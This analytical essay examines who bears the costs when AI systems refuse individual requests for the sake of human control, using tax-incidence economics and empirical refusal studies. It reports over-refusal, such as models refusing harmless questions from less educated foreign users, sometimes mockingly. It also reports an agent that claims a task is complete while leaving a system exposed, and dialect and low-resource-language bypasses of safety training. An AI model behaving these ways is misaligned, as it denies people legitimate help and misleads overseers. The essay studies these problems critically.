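# Who Bears the Costs When AI Systems Refuse Individual Requests

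## What per-request refusals are and why they are proposed to protect human control

A *per-request refusal* is a decision by an AI system, such as a chatbot or software agent, to decline one request based on what that request and its context show. For example, developers already train their models to refuse help with building weapons. Models could also refuse requests that are harmless individually but would together weaken *human control*, meaning people's collective ability to steer the economy, the state and the other institutions they live under.

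Suppose a department manager needs to fill a post. Until last year, she and four colleagues read the applications, argued over them and voted. Now she asks an AI system to read all two hundred and pick the person to hire, which the law where she works allows. The choice may well be better than the committee's, and her four colleagues have an afternoon free. This is *delegation*, which means handing an AI system a decision or task that a person would have handled. Now suppose that managers everywhere do the same, followed by the people who set budgets, choose suppliers and hear appeals. After some years, few people have much say in who works where or on what terms, although no single request caused this.

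### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest version of this worry in *Gradual Disempowerment*. People keep economies, states and cultures roughly in line with what they want partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. But much of this alignment, they argue, exists because institutions cannot run without people. Firms need workers and customers. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60 percent for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, clerks, judges and soldiers, any of whom can question or refuse an order. Institutions that depend on people in these ways have reason to keep them housed, trained and reasonably willing. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever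 seen a society without it.

AI could remove the dependence one task at a time. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to hand over business decisions such as hiring, investment and the choice of suppliers. A firm that insists on close human oversight becomes slower and more expensive than a rival that does not, so even managers who would rather keep the committee come under pressure to drop it. As AI systems do more of the work, wages fall as a share of income, and households matter less as buyers. Governments that rely on taxes from AI profits have less reason to educate their citizens or listen to them. Such governments are comparable to rentier states, which draw their income from oil or similar revenues and so depend less on their citizens' consent.

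The damage also spreads to politics. Companies that profit from replacing people have a motive to lobby for laws that make replacement easier, and a government that needs its citizens less will resist less. *Gradual disempowerment* is the loss of human control through many small delegations like these, with no single harmful act. It can happen without any AI system rebelling, even if each one does exactly what its user asked. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder outcome, in which people stay comfortable but decide little, from a severe one, in which people can no longer secure land, energy or food. They consider the severe outcome possible and perhaps irreversible.

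When looms and calculators took over tasks, workers moved on to other ones, and one could object that the same will happen with AI. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines replaced narrow tasks and left people to judge when and how to use them, whereas AI may come to compete across nearly all cognitive work, including that judgment. If people keep finding work that institutions cannot get done without them, institutions will still depend on people and the argument will be much weaker.

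Another doubt is whether delegation always reduces people's influence. A tenant who has an AI system draft her objection to an eviction gains influence by delegating. Kulveit and colleagues accept this at least in part, since they list AI delegates that would argue for a person's interests among the ways to strengthen human influence. They leave open how to tell help that extends human abilities from help that displaces human influence, and at what threshold the loss becomes critical. They also don't estimate how much control people lose through a single delegation. Their argument rests on economic reasoning and historical analogy, which support the direction of the effect much better than its size.

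### Limits on AI influence, and where refusals fit

Kulveit and colleagues propose three kinds of measure to limit AI influence directly. The first is regulation that mandates human oversight of critical decisions and restricts AI systems' autonomy in particular domains, ownership of assets, or participation in markets. For the manager, this might mean a law requiring a person to make the final choice. The second is progressive taxes on AI-generated revenue, to fund payments to people and subsidies for human participation in key sectors. They also hope for cultural norms that favour human agency and discourage AI that is too autonomous or unaccountable, so that a company would be a little ashamed to let software pick its staff.

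Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that all three have weaknesses. Such limits will often sacrifice something of value, and the more they sacrifice, the stronger the incentive to get around them. A firm that gains a lot from automated hiring, for example, will meet an oversight rule by having a person sign whatever the software recommends. Limits also work poorly unless most countries adopt them, since countries that adopt them may lose economic ground to those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI influence to serve mostly as stopgaps. Taxes have a further problem. If people come to live on payments from the state, the state gains leverage over them, which moves the problem from the economy into politics.

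The paper does not include refusals by AI models among its remedies, but the case for them starts from a point it makes elsewhere. Soldiers and officials have always been able to refuse orders, and that ability has restrained the people who give them. An AI system that replaces an official and obeys every instruction removes this restraint. Training a model to refuse certain requests would restore some of it. Developers can also introduce refusals without waiting for legislation, and the refusals take effect when a task is delegated and apply in every country where the product is sold.

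A refusal distributes its burden differently from the main alternatives, a uniform cap and a price. A *uniform cap* limits how much each user may delegate, using the same formula for everyone. For example, a government might let each employer delegate at most a fifth of its hiring decisions. A *price* is a charge or tax on each unit of delegation, the same for every user, such as twenty dollars for each hiring decision that an AI system makes. The progressive taxes in *Gradual Disempowerment* are similar, but they take a larger share from those with more AI revenue. Under a cap, the manager can choose which posts the committee should still fill, and under a price, she can decide whether the afternoon is worth twenty dollars. A refusal gives her no such choice about the refused request.

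### Three kinds of refusal

Refusals look much the same to users, but the reasons for them differ. Evidence about one kind of refusal can therefore lead to badly wrong conclusions about the others.

One kind is the *refusal of a power grab*. For example, an AI system might refuse a minister who asks it to plan the indefinite postponement of an election and the arrest of the judges who might object. The harm is clear from the request itself, and a single success could be disastrous. The minister's request is a *power-shifting request*, meaning a request for help in gaining power, reducing another party's power, or both. Most power-shifting requests are ordinary, such as a candidate asking for a campaign plan, a union asking for help winning a strike ballot, or a new company asking how to win an older one's customers. The refusal of a power grab applies only to plainly illegitimate requests.

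The manager would face a different kind of refusal, a *refusal for the sake of the total*. Her request is legitimate and harmless, but the system declines it because of the combined effect of millions like it. The system can't see that effect from the conversation. Two hundred job applications don't show how many other managers asked for the same thing that day, or how many hiring committees are left in the country. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, but that fraction describes a whole economy and can't be measured from a single chat. A model could refuse for this reason only by following a general rule about types of decisions.

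Suppose a million such delegations would together do total damage *D* to human control. Refusing one of them prevents, on average, a millionth of *D*, while the manager loses the entire value of the help. Nobody could justify that refusal by its own effect, so a defender has to justify the policy. A policy that a model applies a million times might prevent a large part of *D*, but only if the people it turns away don't get the same help elsewhere. If half of them do, up to half of the protection is lost, and the other half of the people still go without the help.

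The last kind is the *false refusal*, also called over-refusal, in which the system refuses a request that the provider's own rules would allow. Suppose the manager keeps her committee and asks only for a one-page summary of each application, but the system declines because of a phrase about rejecting candidates. This refusal is an error and does not protect human control.

Whether a refusal counts as false depends on the provider's rules. If the rules require the model to leave hiring decisions to people, declining the manager's original request is correct, even if it annoys her, but it is a mistake if the rules permit the request.

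### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI publishes its rules for model behaviour in its *Model Spec* (2025). The October 2025 edition sets out a few red-line principles for all uses of the company's models. One is that people should control both how AI is used and how its behaviour is shaped. Under this principle, OpenAI promised not to let anyone use its models for targeted or large-scale exclusion, for manipulation, for undermining human autonomy or for eroding participation in civic processes.

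A new edition followed on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two editions and found the red-line principles unchanged. OpenAI has regrouped the rest around five values, including human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most of the rules remain defaults that users and developers can change. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully follow the document.

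Microsoft has taken a similar step for the models it builds itself. On 14 September 2026 it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which sets behavioural boundaries for those models (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described it to Reuters as a constitution of sorts for future models (*Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). According to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, Microsoft means the 37-page draft to guide development in 2027 and beyond, with the aim that people keep meaningful control over the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.

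Both companies make human control an aim of the rules they write for their models. The minister's plan for the election clearly crosses OpenAI's red line, but the manager's request is much harder to fit under it. "Undermining human autonomy" could be stretched to cover a hiring committee that no longer meets. However, the other items on the list are things that one party uses a model to do to others, and the manager isn't doing anything like that.

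Other passages favour the manager more directly. In the 2025 edition, OpenAI told its models to obey users and developers except where a request falls into specific categories that call for refusal or a safer partial answer. In the 2026 edition, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model that privately decides what a person really wants, or "what future society should choose", "undermines human agency by substituting its ...". A model would be doing roughly this if it turned the manager away because it had concluded on its own that society ought to keep its hiring committees. OpenAI wants the model to raise considerations that the user may have missed and help her reflect on them. Here, the model might mention what the committee used to contribute and then provide the ranking she asked for. Refusing her looks like a false refusal unless a written rule prohibits delegated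 hiring, in which case the model would no longer be acting on a private judgment.

Microsoft's stated aim concerns a different relationship, the one between people and the AI systems they build. Control over an AI system does little by itself for human control in the wider sense. An AI system that anybody could switch off at any moment might still choose every new employee in the country, because managers ask it to and never want to switch it off. The aim of keeping people in control of AI does not settle what to do when a person chooses to hand over a decision.

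In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, treat people's control of their future as a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such a limit would bind the companies that build AI but would not affect the manager's request. At least one large developer's published rules clearly support refusing to help with power grabs, while refusing individual requests because of their combined effect is still mainly a proposal. A developer that wanted this second kind of refusal would have to write the rule and name the decisions it covers.

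### The question of who pays

Any such rule burdens someone, and its wording is a poor guide to whom. Economists use the word *incidence* for who ends up bearing a cost, as opposed to whom the rule names. For example, a tax on landlords falls partly on tenants if rents go up. A rule against delegated hiring applies to every manager, but some can get around a refusal more easily than others. A manager at a small charity may have to spend the weekend reading two hundred applications. A manager at a company with its own engineers can reword the request, buy the service from a different provider, or run an *open-weight model*, one whose parameters anybody can download and use without the developer's supervision.

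Ordinary and determined users differ in their *workaround cost*, which is the time, money, skill or risk a refused user needs to get the same help by the easiest other route. This cost is high for an *ordinary user* relative to what the request is worth to them, and low for a *determined user*. A determined user can have any intentions, and may be a criminal or a large firm in a hurry. OpenAI counted on some switching of this kind in 2025, when it explained why it lets developers who build on its models set their own restrictions. It expected developers who restrict their users too much to be less competitive in an open market.

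That expectation is good news for users who can switch to another system, but less good for a policy of refusal, because the delegations that matter most to human control may be the ones with the most money behind them. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns about incentives to get round a limit, and that warning applies most strongly to these delegations. The manager at the charity might then lose the AI's help while the total amount of delegation hardly changes, which would bear on whether the burden is fair as well as on whether the policy works. Alternatively, most people who meet a refusal may stop there, including those at large firms, in which case the burden would be spread across many users and be small for each. Which of these outcomes is more likely remains an open question.

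## How a refusal's cost depends on the user's alternatives

A user who meets a refusal can give up and lose whatever the help was worth to her, or she can get the same help some other way and pay for the trouble. Call the value of the help *v* and the workaround cost *k*. A sensible user picks the smaller loss, so the refusal costs her min(*v*, *k*), meaning whichever of the two numbers is lower. If the system refuses requests like hers with probability *r*, then each time she asks she can expect to lose

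*r* × min(*v*, *k*).

The refusal stops her request only if *k* exceeds *v*.

### Two managers

Suppose the charity manager wants an AI system to rank a dozen applicants for a Saturday job, and the ranking is worth $4 to her. If the system refuses, the cheapest way to get the ranking elsewhere is a month's subscription to another chatbot, which would cost her $10 including the time to set it up. She reads the applications herself instead, so the refusal costs her $4. A manager at a large company wants a ranking of applicants for a senior post. The ranking is worth $50 to him. His company already pays for a second provider, so a refusal costs him only the $1 of his time it takes to send the request there.

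If the system refuses one such request in ten, the charity manager loses an average of 40 cents per request, a tenth of what the help is worth to her. The company manager loses an average of 10 cents, a five-hundredth of what the help is worth to him.

Only refusing her request changes who makes a hiring decision, so any protection the rule gives to human control comes from that refusal, and she loses the full value of the help. Refusing the company manager costs the manager a dollar and does not protect human control.

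The table shows what happens to the two managers as the workaround cost changes.

| User | *v* | *k* | Result | Cost of the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity manager | $4 | $10 | gives up | $4 |
| Charity manager, once a cheaper chatbot appears | $4 | $3 | works around it | $3 |
| Company manager | $50 | $1 | works around it | $1 |
| Company manager, once workarounds get harder | $50 | $10 | works around it | $10 |
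| Company manager, once workarounds get very hard | $50 | $60 | gives up | $50 |

A refusal's cost to the user rises with the cost of a workaround, *k*, until *k* reaches what the request is worth to the user, *v*, and then stays flat. Making workarounds harder therefore can't hurt the charity manager any further, but it can multiply the company manager's cost by ten without stopping him. A cheaper chatbot saves the charity manager only a dollar and removes all of the protection the refusal provided.

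A refusal stops requests worth less than their own workaround cost, which aren't always the least valuable ones. A $9 request from the charity fails while a $2 request from the company succeeds. Stopping the $4 request and letting the $50 one through could still be acceptable if both delegations did equal damage to human control, because stopping the less valuable one would prevent some of the damage at a smaller loss. But the damage is unlikely to be equal if the company fills thousands of posts a year and the charity fills three.

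### What goes into the workaround cost

The user can reword the request, switch to another provider or get an exemption, and *k* is the lowest of the three costs. Rewording takes roughly the effort of one attempt divided by the chance that it works. If an attempt takes two minutes and one in four succeeds, the user spends eight minutes on average. For some requests, no wording works. Switching takes money and time, and the result may be worse. If the other system's ranking is worth $1.50 less to the manager, that $1.50 is part of the cost of switching.

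An exemption requires the user to prove who she is or why she needs the help. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025), which proposes opening restricted topics to verified users, suggests that refusal messages name the verification that would unlock the answer, which would at least save the user from having to search for it. It also acknowledges that some verifications may be too difficult to obtain, and a user who can't obtain one has only the other two routes.

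A developer has limited power over *k* because only the user's cheapest route counts. Suppose rewording a request costs the user $1, switching to a competitor's model costs $6, and getting an exemption costs $40. If the developer trains its model to refuse the request however it is worded, *k* rises only to $6, because the user can then switch. To raise *k* further, the developer would need its competitors to refuse the same requests, and even then users could turn to open-weight models.

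The workaround cost per request also falls with volume. Connecting a company's hiring software to a second provider might cost a one-time $5,000, which is 50 cents per ranking over ten thousand rankings but $25 per ranking over two hundred. The users who delegate most, whose requests matter most to the total, are therefore likely to have the lowest cost per request.

### The rule from tax economics

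Economists long ago reached a similar result about who bears a tax. American law, for example, splits the payroll tax equally between employers and employees, but *Tax Incidence* (Fullerton and Metcalf, 2002) reports that in the standard view employees bear all of it through lower wages.

The burden depends on how readily each side of the market changes its behaviour when the price moves. Economists measure this with an *elasticity*, the percentage change in the quantity bought or sold when the price changes by one percent. For a small tax in a competitive market, the share that falls on buyers is

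*e*<sub>S</sub> / (*e*<sub>S</sub> + *e*<sub>D</sub>),

where *e*<sub>S</sub> is the elasticity of supply and *e*<sub>D</sub> is the size of the elasticity of demand. If *e*<sub>S</sub> is 1 and buyers barely respond, with *e*<sub>D</sub> at 0.25, they bear 80 percent of the tax. If they have good substitutes and *e*<sub>D</sub> is 4, they bear 20 percent. The side less able to switch pays more.

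Stantcheva (2021), in *Lecture 3*, applies this rule to a one-cent-per-ounce soda tax in Berkeley, California. Buyers can drink something else or shop in another town. In the extreme case where they all do so at the slightest price rise, Berkeley's shops have to absorb the tax. But the shops' workers can take jobs in nearby Oakland, and investors can eventually move their money elsewhere. The tax then falls on Berkeley's landowners, who can't move their land and have to accept lower rents. Stantcheva notes that in practice all of these groups share the burden.

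When an AI system refuses a request, the company manager is like the soda buyer who shops elsewhere, and the charity manager is like the landowner. The provider also bears part of the burden because it loses the company's business. The comparison is imperfect because a tax changes a price that everyone in the market faces, whereas how hard a refusal is to work around depends on the user. A tax also raises revenue that a government can spend or give back, while the hours people spend rewording requests are lost.

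The formula also assumes that users know their alternatives, so *r* × min(*v*, *k*) is too low for people who misjudge them. Stantcheva describes an experiment by Chetty, Looney and Kroft in which a supermarket added tags showing the price with sales tax to some of its products. Sales of those products fell by about two units from a base of about 25, although the tax hadn't changed. People who overlook a tax don't adjust to it, so they tend to bear more of it. Likewise, if the charity manager believes a workaround would cost $10, when a free chatbot would do the job for $1 of her time, she gives up and loses $4 instead of $1. Another user might spend $3 of effort on rewording, fail, and then give up a $4 request, losing $7.

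### When hassle sorts people well, and when it sorts them badly

Users who push past a refusal may be the ones who need the help most. Nichols and Zeckhauser made this argument about welfare programmes in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (1982). They used the word *ordeal* for a burden that people must bear to qualify for a benefit and that is of no use to anyone in itself. Eyal and Herlitz give long waits, travel and form-filling in health care as examples.

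In Nichols and Zeckhauser's illustration, one person would gain 100 units of wellbeing from a payment (*v* = 100 in the notation above) and another would gain 10. A hassle that takes away 11 units (*k* = 11) deters the second person, while the first still gains 89. The government finds out who needs the money without investigating anyone. A refusal that users can work around has the same structure, whether or not the developer intended it. It might deter the manager who asks for a ranking only because the button is there, but not the one who has more applications than they can handle.

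That result depends on both people finding the workaround about equally burdensome. If the burden is 120 for the needier person and 5 for the other, the needier one gives up and the other goes ahead. Nichols and Zeckhauser therefore require an ordeal to burden impostors, their term for people who don't need the benefit, substantially more than the intended recipients. They also accept that any workable rule will deny benefits to some people who should have them. For example, Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, would cover a girl with viral encephalitis only if she stayed in hospital, though she preferred to be at home. President Reagan had the requirement waived for her, but few patients could hope for such an exemption.

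In their argument, the person who bears the restriction is compensated in a way that a refused user is not. In one of their numerical examples, a low-wage worker must earn less than she would like in order to qualify for a payment. Because this restriction makes it unattractive for a better-paid worker to pose as poor, the government can raise the payment from 1.25 to 1.575, which leaves the low-wage worker better off despite the restriction. A refused user gets no such increase and only shares, with everyone else, in whatever human control the policy preserves.

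We can't tell from theory alone which people a hassle will screen out. *Ordeal Mechanisms in Targeting* (Hanna, Alatas and colleagues, 2012) points out that an hour in a queue costs a rich person more money but may do a poor person more harm. *Self-Targeting* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2014) reports the same team's test of this in 400 Indonesian villages. The programme paid very poor families about $130 a year for six years. In half of the villages, chosen at random, households had to travel to a registration site and queue to take a test of their assets. In the other half, officials listed households likely to qualify, visited them at home and enrolled those who passed the same test.

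Applying cost a household about $1.70 in time and travel. Recipients in the villages that required an application consumed 21 percent less per person than recipients in the other villages, so the money reached poorer people. The very poorest households were also twice as likely to receive it. Even so, only about 60 percent of the very poor applied. When the researchers moved some registration sites further away, fewer people came, but those who did were no poorer. Alatas and colleagues conclude that the asset test was the main reason applicants were poorer. Better-off households expected to fail it, so even a small cost kept them from applying.

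Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, found the opposite in the United States. They studied 118 closings of Social Security offices, where staff help people apply for disability benefits but don't decide who gets them. They compared areas that lost their nearest office with areas that would lose theirs several years later. After a closing, applications fell by 10 percent and the number of people who received benefits fell by 16 percent, so the chance that an application succeeded fell to about 93 percent of its earlier level (0.84/0.90). The closings had discouraged mostly people who would have qualified.

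After the closings, applications fell by 14 percent among people who had not finished high school, 7 percent among high school graduates and 5 percent among college graduates. People who had other ways to apply used them, and online applications rose by 14 percent and applications through a lawyer or other representative by 26 percent. Among adults, the drop was half as large in the programme that accepted online applications as in the one that did not, though applicants to the first were also better off. Deshpande and Li estimate that the social costs of the closings were 5.4 times the benefits. If only the most severely disabled people count as deserving, the benefits exceed the costs, because the closings deterred few people in that group.

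The kind of hassle probably explains much of the difference between the two countries. People in Indonesia had to walk and wait, after local meetings had explained the process to them, while people in the United States lost help with complicated paperwork. Deshpande and Li show that the result reverses in Nichols and Zeckhauser's model when the hassle takes mental effort rather than time, because it burdens less able people more.

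Getting past an AI refusal seems more like the paperwork. The user has to guess which phrase caused the refusal, know which other system would help, or be able to run an open-weight model. Refusals also aren't backed by an asset test, unless the provider offers exemptions and checks who deserves them. Neither study involved AI, but together they suggest that refusals are more likely to screen out people who cope badly with hassle than people who have little need for the help.

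### Costs outside the formula

Some users stop asking after a refusal. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), an interview study of people who had turned to chatbots for mental health support, found that some later came to accept a refusal, some abandoned the system, and one moved from ChatGPT to Gemini. Abandoning the system can cost a user far more than the refused request. Suppose the charity manager has ten requests, each worth $4, and the system would refuse only the first. She loses $4 if she carries on, but $40 if she concludes that the system is useless for hiring and has no cheap alternative. A count of refusals would miss $36 of that loss, because she never makes the other nine requests.

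A refusal can also harm people other than the user. Imagine a technician who protects a clinic's computers and asks an AI system to explain a suspicious program. The answer would save her $4 of effort and the clinic's patients $30 of expected harm, and a workaround would cost her $10. If she considers only her own effort, she gives up, and the refusal costs $34 in total even though a $10 workaround would have avoided it. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) documents refusals of this type, using requests from student teams defending live systems in a sanctioned competition. It also warns that an automated agent may be unable to reword a refused request, and may leave a system exposed while reporting the task as complete. Such an agent has in effect an infinite *k*, though its operator could lower it by programming the agent to try again with a different model.

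Third parties can also gain from a refusal. For example, the charity manager's colleagues benefit if they keep their say in who joins them. A full account would weigh these gains against the harm to people like the clinic's patients.

Providers also have costs, because they must screen every request to refuse a few. *SkillShield* (2026) describes written security rules for AI coding agents that add 2,100 to 2,400 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) to every model call. At a hypothetical price of $2 per million tokens, that is a little under half a cent per call, or about $4,500 for a million calls, nearly all of them innocent. If the provider raises its prices to cover this, customers who never meet a refusal pay too, and those who can't easily leave pay the most. Rules about delegated hiring might need more or less text.

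Enforcement also creates work for people outside the company. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys 230 publications and records on AI in scientific publishing, where journals and conferences have introduced detectors, disclosure rules and submission limits. It concludes that these safeguards shift labour, errors and enforcement work from one group to another, and that adopting a safeguard does not show that it deters anyone or spreads its burden fairly.

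### What it would take to measure the variables

The refusal rate *r* is the easiest to measure. It takes a sample of real requests and a reliable way to label refusals. The rate needs to be broken down by who asked and for what, because a single average could hide a large difference between the charity's rate and the company's.

To measure *v*, economists would ask how much money a person would give up to avoid the loss, which Fullerton and Metcalf treat as the most direct measure of a tax burden. But the company manager would pay at most $1 to avoid a refusal, because the workaround costs him $1, so the $50 would not show up in his answer. To learn *v*, a researcher would have to ask what he would pay if no other system could help him, or time how long the task takes without AI.

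Researchers could measure *k* by giving people refused requests and recording what they spend on each route, including failed attempts. They could also infer it from behaviour, as Deshpande and Li did for the disability offices. They estimated from the fall in applications that potential applicants would forgo $670 in expected benefits to avoid the extra congestion at neighbouring offices, only $50 to avoid the longer drive, which is the most visible obstacle, and $510 to avoid the other burdens of changing offices.

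Each person's *v* has to be paired with that same person's *k*. The two managers' average *v* is $27 and their average *k* is $5.50. With those averages, the formula would predict that neither manager gives up and that the two refusals cost $11 in total. In fact, one manager gives up and the total is $5.

Chat logs can supply part of the answer. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, estimated how refusals affect what users do next by comparing nearly identical prompts that the same model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, largely by chance. In about half of the cases with enough data, a refusal lowered the share of users who sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. But a user who stops sending messages may have given up, with *k* above *v*, or may have switched to a rival's chatbot, with *k* below *v*. Researchers can't tell which from one provider's logs, so they would have to follow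 the same people across providers or ask them what they did next.

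## Whose legitimate requests are refused

A model might refuse one user more often than another because of who she appears to be, or because her work involves subjects close to those its developer restricts. Either would raise *r*, the refusal rate in the cost formula, for someone who asks in good faith. In current models, the evidence that refusal rates vary with a user's work is much stronger than the evidence that they vary with who she appears to be.

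### The same question from different people

To find out whether a model treats people differently, researchers have to keep the request the same and change only the person. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2026) did this by placing short, invented first-person biographies before 1,817 multiple-choice questions, 1,000 from science exams and 817 from a test of common misconceptions. The biographies described people with more or less education, from the United States or abroad, some of whom spoke poor English. A response counted as a refusal if the model picked none of the answers. The table gives the percentage of questions each model refused.

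| User | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 3.61 | 0.19 | 1.95 |
| US, more educated | 3.32 | 0.05 | 1.16 |
| US, less educated | 3.01 | 0.02 | 1.55 |
| Foreign, more educated | 3.77 | 0.02 | 0.6 |
| Foreign, less educated | 10.9 | 0.03 | 1.83 |

Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus refused less educated foreign users, including the non-native English speakers, three times as often as users with no biography. The increase appeared only when users were both foreign and less educated. The model refused less educated Americans slightly less often than anyone else, and being foreign made almost no difference by itself. Only Claude 3 Opus showed this increase. GPT-4 refused almost nothing, and Llama 3 8B refused less educated foreign users about as often as users with no biography.

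Many of the refused questions posed no danger. The model would decline to answer a less educated user "based on the background you shared", although it answered the same question correctly for a more educated one. Poole-Dayan and her colleagues found condescending or mocking language in 44 percent of the refusals addressed to less educated users, compared with under 1 percent of those addressed to more educated users. They suspect that training on human ratings may teach a model to withhold an answer from people who might be misled by it.

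If the charity manager, with her $4 request and $10 workaround, had been one of these users, refusals would have cost her an average of 44 cents per request instead of 14.

However, all three models date from 2024, and the experiment used biographies in place of real users. GPT-4 wrote many of the biographies when asked for someone "very uneducated", and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that language models tend to caricature the people they imitate. Few people introduce themselves this way before asking a question, but a chatbot with a memory feature may store similar facts about its users. The experiment was meant to imitate that case.

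The less educated users also got worse answers when the model did respond. Claude 3 Opus answered 96 percent of the science questions correctly when given no user biography, but only about 80 percent for less educated Iranians. GPT-4, which hardly ever refused them, still scored two to three points lower in the same comparison. Refusal counts omit these wrong answers, which users may act on, whereas a refused user at least knows to look elsewhere.

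### Stating an identity and sounding like one

The way people write can reveal a background they never mention. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) compared the effects of stating an identity and writing in a dialect. They gave two small open-weight models, Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 3 VL 8B, the openings of 2,219 Wikipedia sentences on gender, race, religion and politics, and asked for a one-sentence reply. In half the conditions, the user said he was a Black, white or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In the other half, he stated no identity and wrote the instruction in African American Vernacular English, Singlish (the colloquial English of Singapore) or standard American English.

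Qwen refused no requests. Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who said he was Black than one who said he was white, and 1.8 points less likely to refuse one who said he was Singaporean. The estimated chance of a refusal fell to nearly zero with the dialect prompts. Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that the dialect bypasses the model's safety training.

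Their raw counts support a more modest conclusion. Of the 1,743 responses that failed to do the task, 38 were outright policy refusals and 1,705 were evasions, such as asking the user to provide the full prompt. The user who said he was Black received 630 of these evasions. Prompts in African American Vernacular English received 116, those in standard English with no stated identity 95, and those in Singlish 16. Writing in African American Vernacular English therefore avoided the increase in evasions that came with stating an identity, but it did not bring evasions below the level for standard English.

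White users also met more evasions when the prompt introduced them. The white and Singaporean introductions account for the remaining 848 evasions, or 424 each on average, more than four times the number for standard English without an introduction. Perhaps an extra sentence about the user made it harder for a small model to identify where the task began. That would explain why so many of its replies were requests for the full prompt, but not why the Black user fared worse than the white one.

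Stated identities have affected refusals less in most newer models. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested 16 open-weight models with 15 personas based on gender, race, religion and disability. The models had to adopt each persona and then classify a text, which is less like responding to a real user than reading a user's biography is. When the task was to judge whether a text was offensive, Llama 2 13B refused 87 percent of the time, while the much newer Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1 percent of the time. The rate for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 17 percent to zero in two generations. The rate for Google's Gemma rose from 0.2 percent in an early 7B model to 13 percent in the later Gemma 2 9B, and nearly all of those refusals disappeared when the researchers removed the persona.

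Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier work probably overestimated the effect of personas, because the choice of model and task matters more. On average, the 16 models refused 15 percent of the offensiveness judgments but only 1.4 percent of the logic questions.

The Black persona was refused most often, at 14.7 percent on average, followed by the white persona at 12.3 percent, ahead of the transgender and Muslim personas at about 8 percent. Because the white persona ranks so high, it seems more likely that any mention of race raises the chance of refusal than that models simply treat disadvantaged people worse. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) supports this explanation with examples in which models refused harmless prompts just because they named a religious or ethnic group. After adjusting for the toxicity of the prompts about each group, it found gaps between groups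 of at most 1.2 percentage points in Llama 3 8B and 2.2 points in a model called Teuken.

In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested models, including some released in autumn 2026, with prompts from 2,700 invented users. The users differed in political views, race, gender, age and education, and each asked survey questions about contested political issues. On the first attempt, Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 17.9 percent of these prompts, GPT-6 Luna refused 2.4 percent, and most of the open-weight models refused less than 1 percent.

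In three of the five models that refused at least 1 percent of the time, the widest gap in refusal rates was between races or political views rather than levels of education. In the other two, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, no gap exceeded 5 points. In the two Llama models, refusal rates varied by only 2 to 6 points across levels of education, and by similar amounts across gender and age. They varied more with the topic and the user's stated politics. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused white users 22 percent of the time, more often than users of any other race.

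These results are evidence against a large education gap in current models, but they don't rule out a small one. A model that refuses only 2.4 percent of prompts could refuse one group twice as often as another without a gap of 5 percentage points. Many of the refusals may also have been correct under the provider's rules, because the prompts asked the model for its own rating of a political statement. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also did not vary how well the user spoke English, so they did not test the combination of low education and poor English that tripled refusals in Claude 3 Opus.

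### Users who write in other languages

Users reveal their language to a model just by writing in it. Evidence on safety training suggests that models refuse Swahili speakers less often than English speakers, though one might expect the opposite because developers do most of their testing in English. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) grouped 23 languages by how much data exists in each and measured how often models refused harmful requests. The average refusal rate was 88 percent in the languages with the most data, 79 percent in the middle group, and 44 percent in those with the least. In the last group, the models often answered harmful requests as well as harmless ones.

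False refusals can depend on the language of the prompt. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models neutral prompts about demographic groups in English and Swahili. GPT-5.2 refused 169 of the English prompts and none of the Swahili ones. More than 60 percent of the refused prompts were about race or ethnicity. A likely explanation is that the model had learned to react to particular English phrases rather than their meaning. Google's Gemini refused none in either language, so this is a fault of GPT-5.2 and not of language models in general.

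In *TukaBench* (2026), which covers English and six African languages, models often refused close to half of a set of harmless prompts, perhaps because the prompts contained words that looked unsafe. These prompts were chosen to test safety behaviour, so the refusal rate is a poor guide to everyday use. The languages differed more clearly in how often models gave irrelevant or nonsensical answers, which were more common in the African languages.

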